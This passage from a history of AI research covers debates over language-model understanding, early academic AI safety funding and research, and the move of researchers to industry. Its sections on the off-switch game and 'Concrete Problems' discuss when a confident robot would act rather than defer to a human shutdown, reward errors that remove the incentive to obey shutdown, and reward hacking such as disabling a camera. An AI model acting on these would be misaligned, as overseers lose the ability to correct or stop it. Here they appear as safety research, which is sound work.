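Marcus cited a new experiment to support his case. In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2017) introduced SCAN, a miniature language of 13 words and 20,910 commands. A network had to translate each command into a series of actions. "Jump left" becomes a left turn and a jump, and "jump around right" becomes a right turn and a jump, repeated four times. Lake and Baroni tried 180 versions of the recurrent network, which reads a sentence one word at a time and was then the standard design for machine translation. The results depended on how they divided the commands between training and testing.

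| Training commands | Test commands | Best average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A random 80 percent | The other 20 percent | 99.8% |
| All those needing up to 22 actions | Those needing 24 to 48 actions | 20.8% |
| "Turn left" only by itself, other verbs in full | Longer commands containing "turn left" | 90.3% |
| "Jump" only by itself, other verbs in full | Longer commands containing "jump" | 1.2% |

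The networks needed surprisingly little data for the random test. One trained on 4 percent of the commands still got about 93 percent of the rest right. But the networks could not carry out "jump twice" after learning "run", "run twice" and "jump", as a child can.

The network handled new commands containing "turn left" better than those containing "jump" because of what it saw in training. The action of turning left appeared in the answers to many other commands, such as "walk left", so the network could learn how it combines with other actions. The jumping action appeared only with the single word "jump". The network's internal representation of "run" was similar to those of "look" and "walk", but its representation of "jump" was not close to any other. Lake and Baroni conceded that the network might have had too little evidence that jumping is the same kind of action as walking. When they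 added 8 longer commands with "jump" to the training set, accuracy rose to 38 percent, and with 32 it reached 88 percent. The network was learning the pattern gradually, rather than learning a rule that would apply to every command at once. One network handled "jump right and turn left twice" correctly but got the shorter "jump right and turn left" wrong.

SCAN was small enough for any university group to run, and it quickly led to a line of research. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) replied that a network could succeed on SCAN without strong generalization, so the test was weaker than it looked. In *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018), Lake, Baroni and a colleague tested new combinations of words that the network already knew well. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), which reviews these experiments, reports that the follow-up found more evidence of generalization but reached the same conclusion,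 that the networks had not learned the rules. Other researchers changed the networks, and *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) describes a design that did substantially better on SCAN than other recurrent networks.

Large language models then passed the test without any special design. In 2022 Denny Zhou and colleagues at Google prompted a version of GPT-3 to break each command into parts and translate them in order. With 14 worked examples it got at least 99 percent right on every division of the data, including the one by length. But GPT-3 had already read the word "jump" many times and so had ample evidence that it behaves like "walk", which makes the result a weaker reply to Lake and Baroni. Lake and Baroni gave a better reply themselves in a 2023 paper in *Nature*. They trained an ordinary network on a long series of small tasks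 in which the meanings of the words kept changing, an approach they had suggested in 2017. The network then made errors on fewer than 1 percent of the "jump" commands, though it still failed when the answers were longer than those in training. So a standard network can learn to be systematic if its training rewards that, which answers much of Fodor and Pylyshyn's objection.

### HANS: the right answer for the wrong reason

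"The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". A program could recognize this by understanding the grammar, or by noticing that every important word of the second sentence also appears in the first. Changing the first sentence to "The actor was paid by the judge" distinguishes the two methods, because it contains the same words but does not imply that the actor paid the judge.

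McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a test called HANS from pairs like this. They guessed that programs trained to judge whether one sentence implies another would use three shortcuts: answering yes if the words of the second sentence all occur in the first, occur there in an unbroken run, or form a complete grammatical unit of it. For each shortcut they wrote ten templates, five where it gives the right answer and five where it fails, and generated 1,000 sentence pairs from each template. The best of the four programs they tested was BERT, a language model Google had released a few months earlier, which scored 84 percent on the standard test for this task.

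All four models answered yes almost every time, so they were nearly perfect on pairs where the shortcut works and mostly scored below 10 percent where it fails. Guessing would have scored 50 percent. BERT got every pair that swaps subject and object wrong. The test was reasonable for people. Three linguists averaged 97 percent, and crowd workers averaged 76 percent, with errors spread evenly between the two answers.

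McCoy and colleagues blamed mainly the training data. It contained 2,158 examples that fit the word-matching shortcut and only 261 that contradicted it, so the shortcut usually gave the right answer in training. When they added 30,000 HANS-like examples, about 8 percent of the original training set, most of the programs did very well. But BERT still scored 0 on one kind of passive sentence when they left that kind out of the added examples. These results do not show that neural networks are unable to represent grammar, and McCoy and colleagues pointed to other evidence that BERT could.

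Later results support them. In 2020 McCoy, Junghyun Min and Linzen repeated the last stage of BERT's training 100 times, changing only its random elements. The copies all scored about 84 percent on the standard test but between 0 and 66 percent on the swapped sentences, so the original zero was partly due to chance. The same year Lifu Tu and colleagues found that RoBERTa, a larger, better-trained relative of BERT, scored above 70 percent on HANS as a whole, where always answering yes scores 50. They attributed the gain to RoBERTa's ability to learn from the few counterexamples in the data. The problem was not solved in 2020, but more pretraining was reducing it without a new kind of model.

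### The octopus on the telegraph line

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alexander Koller of Saarland University argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that a system trained only to predict text "has a priori no way to learn meaning", a claim that no test score could settle. They call the visible or audible side of language its form, and define meaning as the relation between a form and what a speaker intends to communicate, which lies outside language. A language model's training data consist only of form, so on this definition no amount of data will supply the speaker's intent.

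In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are on separate desert islands joined by a telegraph cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. It then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. Small talk goes well, because a plausible reply is enough. When A describes a coconut catapult and asks for B's opinion, the octopus, which has never connected the words "coconut" and "rope" to any object, repeats something B used to say, such as "Cool idea, great job!" A is satisfied, but only because she supplies the meaning herself. Then a bear attacks, and A asks how to make a weapon from sticks. The octopus has no useful answer. Bender and Koller gave the same question to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and it produced "You're not going to get away with this!"

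The paper won an award at the 2020 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the field's main conference, according to *To Dissect an Octopus*. Doubts about language models were therefore respectable at the time, and a survey two years later found language researchers almost evenly divided on whether such a model could ever understand language.

One objection is that the octopus had too little to learn from. It overheard only two people chatting about their days, while a language model is trained on encyclopedias, survival manuals and novels, and much of what a person knows about bears also comes from words. Bender and Koller answered that quantity is irrelevant, because people keep finding new things to say and the octopus "would need to memorize infinitely many stimulus-response pairs". That would be true of a lookup table, but a system that had learned from text how sticks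 and bears behave could produce new answers to new questions. Researchers have to find out by experiment whether text contains enough information for a system to learn this.

An experiment from 2022 suggests that a network trained only on sequences of symbols sometimes learns about what they represent. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello, without giving it a description of the board. They could read the position of the pieces from the network's internal activity, and when they altered this internal board, the moves it predicted changed to match. Bender and Koller could answer that the network still has no connection to a real board. That is correct by their definition of meaning, but then we can't predict much about what a system will be able to do from its lack of "meaning".

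Their claim was also narrower than many readers noticed. It does not cover models that learn from text paired with pictures, or from examples that state how one sentence relates to another. They also allowed that a model might gain partial grounding from computer code that includes tests with expected results. Developers now train their main models on images, people's ratings of answers and the results of running code. The strict form of the argument therefore does not apply to those products, and a current chatbot will give A sensible advice about the bear.

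### What "Stochastic Parrots" asked for

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) adopted that argument in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, but most of the paper is about the growth of language models. The largest models had grown from about 340 million parameters in 2019 to 1.6 trillion in 2021. Bender and her colleagues asked whether the field had considered the downsides of this growth and who bore them.

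The criticism started with energy use. Training one BERT model used about as much energy as a flight across the United States. A more elaborate procedure, in which a program searches through many possible network designs, had an estimated footprint of 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for an average person. The 284-tonne estimate was unreliable. In 2021 researchers at Google, which had run the search, put the true emissions at roughly 1/88 of that amount. Google had an interest in reporting a low number, but it also had the records of the search.

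The section on training data has held up better. Young people and people in rich countries write more of the internet than others do, so a bigger sample of it is not necessarily more representative. GPT-2's training data included 272,000 documents from unreliable news sites and 63,000 from forums that Reddit had banned. Bender and colleagues wanted developers to collect only as much text as they could document, a limit that no leading developer has accepted.

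"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also warned about how people would use and misuse fluent text. Extremists could fill message boards with it, students could use it for term papers, and an attacker could extract personal details that a model had memorised. Readers might trust a translation because it sounds right. Israeli police had arrested a Palestinian man after software translated the "good morning" in his Facebook post as "attack them". The paper suggested research on watermarks that would make synthetic text detectable, and exercises in which a team imagines that its project has failed and works out why. Much of this is safety research under another name, and researchers can do all of it without believing that models will become very intelligent.

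About a quarter of the papers that Bender and colleagues sampled from the main natural language processing conferences since 2018 cited BERT. They saw this as a misallocation of research effort, because improving test scores with large models took time away from methods that capture meaning or work for languages with little text. The citation count shows how widely BERT had spread, but calling that a waste depends on accepting the octopus argument.

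The paper is also known for a dispute at Google, where Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led an AI ethics team. According to Sánchez García and Gasser's *Stochastic Parrots*, the authors submitted it to a conference in October 2020. In November, Google managers told Gebru to withdraw it or remove the Google employees' names. Gebru set conditions for doing so and said that if Google did not meet them, she would arrange a date to leave. Google replied that it accepted her resignation immediately, while Gebru says the company fired her. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, told staff that the paper ignored too much relevant work, including research on making models more efficient and less biased. Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021, saying she had moved confidential files out of the company.

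The paper appeared in March 2021 with Mitchell listed as "Shmargaret Shmitchell". Bender's slides for a later talk, *On the dangers of stochastic parrots* (2021), credited three more collaborators who are not named on the published version. Dean's objection about efficiency had some merit, as the carbon estimate shows, but a conference can deal with an incomplete literature review without anyone losing a job. The two authors at the University of Washington could publish under their own names without Google's approval. This independence is an advantage of academic safety research over research inside a company, though it gives the company no reason to act on the results.

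### Sutton's case for computing power

Two years earlier Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (in which a program learns from rewards), had argued the other side in *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019). He argues that over 70 years of AI history, researchers who built their own knowledge into programs repeatedly lost to those who used general methods and more computing power. Researchers work as though the available computing power were fixed, which makes human knowledge one of the few ways to improve a program. Adding it helps for a while, but then computing becomes much cheaper, and a general method that can use more of it wins. Sutton cites the 1997 defeat of the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by a program that relied on massive search. Researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess were dismayed, and some said that brute force was not a general strategy.

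Sutton advised researchers to stop building in simple ideas about space, objects or other agents, and to build only methods that can discover such things. This comes close to directly rejecting the list that Lake and colleagues had drawn up. However, that list described what a machine should end up with, and Lake and colleagues allowed that a network might learn those abilities, so their disagreement with Sutton over method is narrower than it looks.

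Events since 2019 have mostly supported Sutton. The models that now pass SCAN and answer Marcus's everyday questions are general networks trained with more computing power and data, and hybrids designed for the purpose did not succeed first. But Sutton's essay gives examples that favour its thesis, and others fit it less well. The network that won ImageNet in 2012, for example, was built to treat an object as the same object wherever it appears in the picture. Sutton himself expressed doubts about language models in a 2025 interview, because they imitate what people write and do not learn from the consequences of their own actions.

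The essay does not address the criticisms in "Stochastic Parrots". Even the most effective method available can spread abuse or leak private data. The essay's message was unwelcome to universities, which had far less computing power than companies and whose main asset was knowledge of the subject.

### Bowman's warning about underclaiming

Samuel Bowman, a language researcher at New York University, had helped build several of the tests that these arguments relied on. In October 2021, *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021) argued that researchers in his field were describing language models as weaker than they were, often by citing the failures of old models as if they applied to all models. Bowman expected that companies that could see their systems working would stop listening to researchers who said the systems understood nothing, and would then ignore them when they correctly said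 that the systems were biased. He also expected that a field that underrated its own technology would not prepare for what more capable versions could do.

Bowman's opening example is a 2017 experiment by Robin Jia and Percy Liang, which Marcus had also used. They added a misleading sentence to passages in a reading test. People were not fooled, but the average score of 16 systems fell from 75 to 36 percent. A prominent 2020 paper by Tal Linzen, who co-wrote the HANS paper, cited this as evidence about "current deep learning systems", but the result was out of date by then. The best system of 2017 had scored 39 out of 100 on the altered passages, and a model from 2019 scored 69. That newer model scored 89 on the original passages, so the misleading sentence still lowered its score by 20 points. Linzen had said that such systems behave unpredictably, and unlike people, on material that differs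 from their training data. Bowman's own figures support that claim, though the problem was smaller by 2020 than the 2017 results suggested.

The evidence on delay is stronger. Bowman took ten random papers from a 2021 conference that analysed pretrained language models. None examined a model released after summer 2019, and five looked only at BERT. The median gap between a model's release and the published analysis was almost three years. The delay mattered a great deal on some tasks. On one test of common sense, which requires working out what a pronoun refers to, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while a newer model with a nearly identical interface scored 96 percent. Ten papers is a small sample, and a check on a second conference found a gap of two years. Even so, anyone reading that literature would have compared the successes of new models with the failures of old ones. This criticism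 does not apply to HANS, because McCoy and colleagues tested BERT within months of its release.

Bowman also objected to how people used the octopus paper. Some cited it as proof that particular models perform badly, and one group cited it to justify a new training technique, although the argument, if correct, applies to anything trained on form alone. Both are misreadings, but Bowman was generous to Bender and Koller when he wrote that their argument makes no prediction about behaviour on language-only tasks. Readers had some reason to think they were predicting failure, because they wrote that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive conversation test, and illustrated this with GPT-2's reply about the bear.

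Last, he criticised tests made from questions that an existing model gets wrong. Unless a model is perfect, one can always collect enough of its mistakes to make a test on which it scores zero. Similar models will also do badly, so the score is a poor measure of ability. He faulted "Stochastic Parrots" for citing such data to support its statement that "no actual language understanding is taking place". But Bender and colleagues cited two studies for that statement, and his criticism applies to only one. In the other, Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao rebalanced a test so that giveaway words no longer favoured either answer, and BERT's score fell to chance. That experiment was fair, but it tested one model from 2018, which is too little to support a claim about language models in general.

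Bowman proposed that anyone who reports a failure should state what kind of model failed, whether better ones exist, and whether somebody designed the test to trick it. His examples suggest that this rule was needed. He gave less evidence about the consequences of underrating models. He cited no company that had dismissed a warning about bias because researchers had underrated its product, and he did not measure how badly the field misjudged its own models. He also underestimated the pace of change himself, expecting upheavals in education, medicine and law "over many years or decades", whereas ChatGPT reached schools thirteen months later.

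Underclaiming leaves a field unprepared for some harms but not others. Bender and colleagues thought language models understood nothing, yet they anticipated automated term papers, extremist propaganda and leaks of private data. They did not discuss what might happen if a very capable model pursued the wrong objective, and a researcher who thinks a model understands nothing has little reason to study its objectives. Bowman gave a page to that possibility, explaining that almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to acquire money or computing power. He noted that the language research literature rarely mentioned it.

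Promoters of deep learning also contributed to this neglect. Bowman quotes Andrew Ng, one of the best known, who compared worrying about powerful AI to worrying about "overpopulation on Mars". Marcus, who had criticised Ng for promising too much, largely agreed with him on this question. By 2021 a single foundation had spent more than $200 million on reducing the risks of advanced AI, and after GPT-3 the researchers it funded were turning to language models. Bowman found that they and the university researchers who studied language models hardly talked to each other.

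## 2014 to 2022: AI safety becomes a university research topic

Bowman had noticed that university researchers and people worried about advanced AI hardly talked to each other. Vincent Conitzer of Carnegie Mellon University and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, explain this gap in their chapter on ethics and safety for AAAI (2025), a panel report on the field's future published by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the main society of AI researchers. They trace the gap to the field's repeated funding collapses. AI researchers had promised too much, other computer scientists came to distrust them, and before the deep learning boom even many people in machine learning avoided the phrase "artificial intelligence". Those who stayed learned not to speculate about the future, and philosophers such as Nick Bostrom of Oxford, whose book *Superintelligence*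 came out in 2014, did so instead.

As AI products spread, some people worried about what would happen if machines became more capable than humans, while others studied harms that were already happening, such as discrimination by software that scores people for risk. Academics were more comfortable studying present harms, and soon there were conferences on them.

Conitzer and Russell took part in this history and both received grants from the first safety program. They are also rather kind to their colleagues, attributing the neglect of AI safety to caution rather than to a mistaken judgement about where AI was going. Some evidence supports their account. When the foundation Open Philanthropy looked for academics to fund in 2016, it knew of no other mainstream researcher as senior as Russell who was as focused on the risks of advanced AI.

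AI researchers, as well as philosophers, considered the subject. In 2009 the same association convened a panel on the long-term future of AI, whose members were willing to judge the odds of an intelligence explosion and reported overall skepticism. Researchers' private estimates may also have been less dismissive than the public mood. Around 2013 Vincent Müller and Bostrom surveyed the 100 most cited authors in AI. Among the 29 who replied, the median estimate was an even chance that machines would be able to do most human jobs by 2050, though so few replies are weak evidence of what the other 71 thought. Caution and disbelief probably both discouraged researchers from working on the subject, and so did the fact that Bostrom's arguments did not come with experiments that a machine learning group could run.

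Without the delay, the field would probably have gained few usable techniques, because deep learning would have made most safety methods from 2005 obsolete. The delay did more harm by leaving the field with fewer researchers. A student who took up the subject in 2008 could have been a professor with students of her own by 2020.

### The 2015 grants

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a young nonprofit in Boston, held a conference on AI in Puerto Rico, after which Elon Musk gave it $10 million for research. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) describes the resulting competition as the first to seek out mainstream academic work on AI safety. Nearly 300 teams applied. FLI chose 37 and planned to give them about $7 million, of which $1,186,000 came from Open Philanthropy, then a project of the charity evaluator GiveWell. (Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety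 Grant Program* later put the first round at $6.5 million.)

The grant winners made the topic look respectable. They included Thomas Dietterich, the sitting president of the AI association; Manuela Veloso, one of its past presidents; and Francesca Rossi, who led the main international AI conference organisation. Dietterich proposed systems that detect situations their designers did not foresee and ask a human for help. Conitzer's team wanted to build moral considerations such as promises and rights into AI. Other grants funded a study of human control over weapons and work on the economics of automation, and a single grant of $1.5 million went to a policy research center under Bostrom. Conitzer and Russell describe two communities but say the division between them was never complete. The grants show that the two were not very separate in 2015, at least among the researchers this one donor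 funded.

Deep learning was under-represented, although it was already the most successful method in the field. GiveWell suspected that money was part of the reason. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) had told finalists that proposals under $100,000 stood a better chance, and some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out. Beliefs about the technology may also have mattered. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who was modelling which safety work to do first, wrote in the project summaries accompanying FLI's *$11M AI safety research program launched* that he did not expect superintelligent systems to have "the same architectures we use today". He was narrowly right, because the transformer, the network design behind current language models, dates from 2017, but it is still a deep network that learns by backpropagation. Even some people who took advanced AI seriously enough to work on it full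 time did not expect it to come from the networks of 2015, and had less reason to study them.

Open Philanthropy reviewed its FLI grant after a year and a half. By then FLI had reported 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that grantees had organised or attended. Daniel Dewey, the foundation's program officer for AI risk, thought four projects were especially likely to help the field grow. The foundation's staff were surprised by how cheap the work was. Many of the projects had budgets averaging around $60,000 a year, less than the cost of one graduate student. However, Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) also records a growing worry that researchers would describe a project as safety research and then do what they had already planned. This makes the 300 applications hard to interpret. Many academics may have wanted to work on safety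 but lacked the money, or many may have already had projects that would fit the call.

### Berkeley's center and the robot that does not know the goal

In August 2016 Russell launched the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at Berkeley, with colleagues there and at Cornell and Michigan. Open Philanthropy (2016) gave it $5,555,550 over five years. Russell already had about $340,000 from FLI, $280,000 from the US defence research agency DARPA and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust in Britain, but would not have announced a center without substantial new money. Open Philanthropy added $200,000 for students and postdocs in 2019, then renewed its support with $11,955,246 over another five years (Good Ventures, *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)*). In total, Open Philanthropy committed about $17.7 million to the center. Russell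 estimated in 2016 that a fully funded center could eventually spend $7 million a year.

The center's best-known idea, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, came from four of its Berkeley members. In ordinary reinforcement learning, engineers write down the reward, and if they get it wrong, a capable program will pursue the wrong thing. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Russell helped develop around 2000, instead uses a person's behaviour to infer the reward she seems to be pursuing. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, identified two flaws in using this method to give robots their goals. First, a robot that watches someone fetch coffee could start pursuing coffee for itself, when it should learn that she wants coffee. Second, a person who makes coffee as efficiently as possible teaches the robot poorly, because she never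 shows it where the spare beans are.

"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" describes a game with two players, a human and a robot, who receive the same reward $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$. The reward depends on the state of the world $s$, the human's action $a^H$, the robot's action $a^R$, and a number or list of numbers $\theta$ that represents what the human cares about. Only the human knows $\theta$. The robot starts with a probability distribution over its possible values and updates that distribution as it watches the human. Because they share a reward, the robot has a reason to learn $\theta$ and the human has a reason to teach the robot, without anybody programming in either motive.

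The paper's example is about office supplies. Each paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the human and each staple $1-\theta$, with $\theta$ between 0 and 1. She makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose $\theta = 0.49$, so she slightly prefers staples, and the robot assumes she simply makes whatever she values most.

| She makes | Worth to her | The robot then makes | Worth to her | Total |
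|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.0 | 51.00 |

An expert simply demonstrating her own preference would make two staples, but the robot would take that as a sign of a strong preference. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02 at the start and gains 4.1 later. She should do this whenever $\theta$ lies between 41/92 and 51/92. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concluded that designers should expect users to demonstrate in order to teach, and that a robot will misread users if it assumes every demonstration is expert behaviour. In their simulations, a robot learned from a person steering it around a grid. Over 500 random sets of preferences, it did better after demonstrations designed to teach than after expert ones.

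### When a robot has reason to defer

The same researchers applied the idea to shutdown in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). A robot can carry out a plan, switch itself off, or wait and let the human decide. Say it believes that the plan is worth 10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −8 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth $0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 8 = 2.8$ on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits, a human who knows her own mind will allow the plan when it is good and stop it when it is bad, which is worth $0.6 \times 10 = 6$. In general, with $U$ for the plan's unknown value,

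$$E[\max(U,0)] \ge \max(E[U],\,0)$$

so a robot that wants what the human wants never loses by letting a perfectly informed and rational human use the switch. It gains whenever it is unsure whether the plan is good. This answers an argument of Bostrom's and others, that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to prevent people from switching it off.

The main objection is that the result depends on the human being reliable and the robot staying uncertain. If the human makes the wrong call with probability $e$, waiting is worth $6(1-e) - 3.2e = 6 - 9.2e$, which is better than acting as long as she errs less than about 35 percent of the time. If the robot learns enough to be 99 percent sure that the plan is good, acting is worth 9.82, and waiting is better only if she errs less than 0.8 percent of the time. The robot would therefore act without waiting for a human who is right 99 times in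 100. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that the robot always defers to a fully rational human, but defers to an imperfect one only if it is uncertain.

If the robot's confidence is justified, overruling the human is what she would have wanted on average, but a robot that is confident and wrong is dangerous. In 2018 Ryan Carey gave examples in which programmers' errors in the set of possible rewards remove the robot's incentive to obey a shutdown command. If none of the rewards it considers is the true one, more evidence can make it surer of a false one. The robot also needs a model of how people fail to act on their wishes, or it will conclude that a procrastinator enjoys missing deadlines. Owain Evans had an FLI grant to work on that problem.

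Another limit, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged, is that their method for finding the best pair of strategies assumes someone can program the human as well as the robot. They called this "clearly infeasible in reality". Still, they had turned a philosophical worry into a game with definitions and theorems that other researchers could challenge, and their simulations didn't need large computers. Their acknowledgements name FLI, DARPA and the new center, so at least some of the early safety money led to work that its recipients would recognise as safety research. Developers later adopted a simpler, related approach, learning from human feedback.

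### Two lists of problems

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" reached far more machine learning researchers. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues published it in June 2016. They defined accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour resulting from poor design, and illustrated five research problems with a cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because going round it takes longer (negative side effects), or switch off its camera so it sees no mess (reward hacking). It needs to learn to throw away sweet wrappers but keep phones, without asking its owner about every object (scalable oversight). It should not experiment with putting a wet mop in an electrical socket (safe exploration), and what it learned in an office may be dangerous in a factory (distributional shift).

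Amodei and his co-authors wrote that accidents can be discussed without extreme scenarios, which can lead to vague speculation. This fits Conitzer and Russell's account well. Readers could work on any of the five problems even if they thought superintelligence was nonsense, and those who feared it could regard the cleaning robot as a small version of the same danger.

Dan Hendrycks, Nicholas Carlini, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt published "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" in September 2021. Large language models existed by then, so there was less need to use an imaginary robot as an example. The paper covered robustness to attacks and rare events, monitoring (including detecting hidden functions in a model), alignment, and using machine learning to make the world around AI safer, for example by improving computer security. For each area it suggested directions that a research group could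 start on. Machine learning advances fastest on problems with a clear measure of success, so this was a sensible way to recruit people, whatever they believed about AGI.

Both lists came partly from industry. Of the six authors in 2016, three worked at Google, one at OpenAI, one at Stanford and one at Berkeley. Of the four in 2021, two were at Berkeley, one at Google and one at OpenAI. The group of people involved was also small. Amodei advised Open Philanthropy and sat on the panel that reviewed the FLI proposals. Steinhardt, an author of both lists, also advised Open Philanthropy and ran a 2016 conference workshop with FLI money. A few well-connected people could put a topic on the agenda quickly, but their enthusiasm is poor evidence that academics in general had changed their minds.

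### Adversarial examples: a measurable problem takes over

Restating a worry as a technical problem can also replace it with an easier one. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues at Google and elsewhere found that changing an image too slightly for people to notice could make a neural network misclassify it. A year later Ian Goodfellow and two colleagues made such a change to a photograph of a panda, and a network classified it as a gibbon with 99.3 percent confidence.

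They explained this with simple arithmetic. Suppose part of a network computes a weighted sum of the input numbers $x_i$ with weights $w_i$. An attacker who may change each input by at most $\epsilon$ does the most damage by moving each one in the direction of its weight's sign, which raises the sum by

$$\epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$$

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers. If the weights have an average size of 0.01 and $\epsilon$ is 0.007, the sum rises by about 10.5, although no single number changes noticeably.

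Adversarial examples gave researchers an unusually well-defined contest. An attacker may alter a test image by up to a fixed amount, $\epsilon$, and the defender's score is the share of altered images that the network still classifies correctly. Anyone with a graphics card could take part, and researchers wrote thousands of papers over the following years. Many of the defences were weak even under these rules. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences that a leading conference had just accepted. Seven worked mainly by hiding the information that attackers use to choose their changes. The three researchers broke six of these seven completely and the other partly.

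Justin Gilmer and colleagues, including Goodfellow, raised a more basic doubt the same year in "Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research", arguing that most papers on defences studied toy games unconnected to any specific security problem. For example, somebody who uploads a pirated film can crop or mirror the picture as much as viewers will tolerate, and has no reason to keep every pixel within 0.007 of the original. Papers often mentioned attacks on the stop signs that self-driving cars read. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that an attacker could knock the sign over, which would always work, and that signs already blow over in the wind.

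The contest did have scientific value, because it showed that networks with excellent test scores relied on features people do not use. The HANS experiments found something similar for language. Researchers also later adapted the contest's attack methods to chatbots, and "Unsolved Problems" called for work on larger and less predictable changes. But the number of papers on tiny changes is a poor measure of how much safer any system became. Skepticism about AGI can't explain this misdirection either, since the problem was popular with people who had no particular view on AGI, as results were easy to score and the work took few resources to start.

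### How much did academics contribute by accident?

Research on adversarial examples is part of a large body of university work that is relevant to safety but does not aim to prevent a catastrophe. In 2020 Gavin Leech, then a doctoral student in AI at Bristol, tried to estimate the value of such work by comparing it with the output of dedicated safety researchers. He associated these researchers with effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good and has long funded work on AI risk. About a third of the dedicated work took place at universities, but he credited it to the movement, so work at Berkeley's center did not count as academic.

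Leech put the number of academic computer scientists working on AI at 84,000 to 103,000. He then estimated the relevant share as

$$\text{relevant share} = (C \times CS \times SL) + (S \times SL)$$

Here $C$ is the share of AI work that aims to improve abilities, and $CS$ is the part of that work that also helps with short-term safety. $S$ is the share that aims directly at short-term safety, and $SL$ is the part of short-term safety work that also helps to control AGI. He then cut the result by 80 percent, because people who are not trying to solve a problem are less likely to solve it. He concluded that the academic contribution was probably at least of the same order as the contribution from dedicated work. He had low confidence in the particular figures and left out industry, other disciplines and the training of students.

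As a hypothetical example, if $C$ is 80 percent, $CS$ 10 percent, $S$ 2 percent and $SL$ 20 percent, the relevant share is 2 percent, or 1,800 of 90,000 academics. Discounting their work by 80 percent leaves the equivalent of 360 dedicated researchers. One review of the dedicated field in 2019 covered about 110 people. The academics would be equivalent to roughly that many dedicated researchers with a 94 percent discount, and to only 36 with a 98 percent discount.

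Most people who replied to Leech criticised the discount. One thought that alignment needs focused attention and that dedicated researchers had done something like 70 percent of the valuable work, which in this example implies a discount of about 97 percent. The same critic considered two results from the dedicated field in 2019 alone more significant than the nine useful academic results Leech had listed from two decades. Another wrote that work on a relevant topic might be 10 percent or 98 percent less useful if the researchers didn't know about the risk. A third expected most of the neighbouring areas on Leech's list to matter little for AGI. On the other side, one reader argued that companies and universities already had strong ordinary reasons to make AI reliable, so dedicated funders were paying for work that would happen anyway.

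The critics had the stronger case about the number. Leech later judged that his figures were wrong but his argument was sound, and he asked for any measure of real productivity to replace the headcount. One of his examples of work that serves both safety and capabilities was robustness, where the headcount would have credited thousands of papers on imperceptible changes to images.

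## Since 2020: Money, computing power and researchers move to companies

Leech's estimate began with the number of academics working on AI, but many people who publish on AI no longer work at universities. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) matched academic papers to US employment records and followed 42,000 AI researchers over two decades. The share working in industry rose from 48 percent in 2001 to 68 percent in 2019.

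Higher pay is an obvious reason for researchers to move to companies. Among the top 1 percent of earners, AI researchers' annual pay in industry rose from about $595,000 in 2001 to $1.94 million in 2021, in 2015 dollars, while pay at universities rose from $301,000 to $392,000. Researchers who left academia for good earned 63 percent more than similar people who changed jobs within it. They also wrote 65 percent fewer papers a year and obtained 530 percent more patents, although their chance of patenting anything rose by only 6 percentage points.

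Akcigit and colleagues count every employer except colleges and a few kinds of training school as industry, so a nonprofit safety organisation or a government laboratory would count as industry, like Google. Their figures end between 2019 and 2021. The growing number of researchers who left academia were mainly young people joining firms that were at least 20 years old and had at least 1,000 employees, which excludes OpenAI (founded in 2015) and Anthropic (2021). The study therefore describes the growth of research at older technology companies better than it describes hiring by today's frontier developers.

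### New PhDs, professors and the few who return

The usual baseline for where new AI PhDs go to work is a 2023 *Science* article by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson. *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research*, a page from MIT IDE, where two of them work, summarises their argument that companies increasingly dominate computing power, large datasets and skilled researchers, the three main ingredients of modern AI research. The share of new AI PhDs from North American universities who went to industry rose from 21 percent in 2004 to almost 70 percent in 2020.

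The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly collection of statistics from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), continues the series to 2024. Its figures cover graduates in the United States and Canada who took a job in industry, academia or government.

| Year | New AI PhDs | To industry | To academia | Industry's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 154 | 76 | 72 | 49% |
| 2016 | 201 | 134 | 63 | 67% |
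| 2020 | 219 | 153 | 61 | 70% |
| 2022 | 362 | 280 | 79 | 77% |
| 2024 | 442 | 288 | 145 | 65% |

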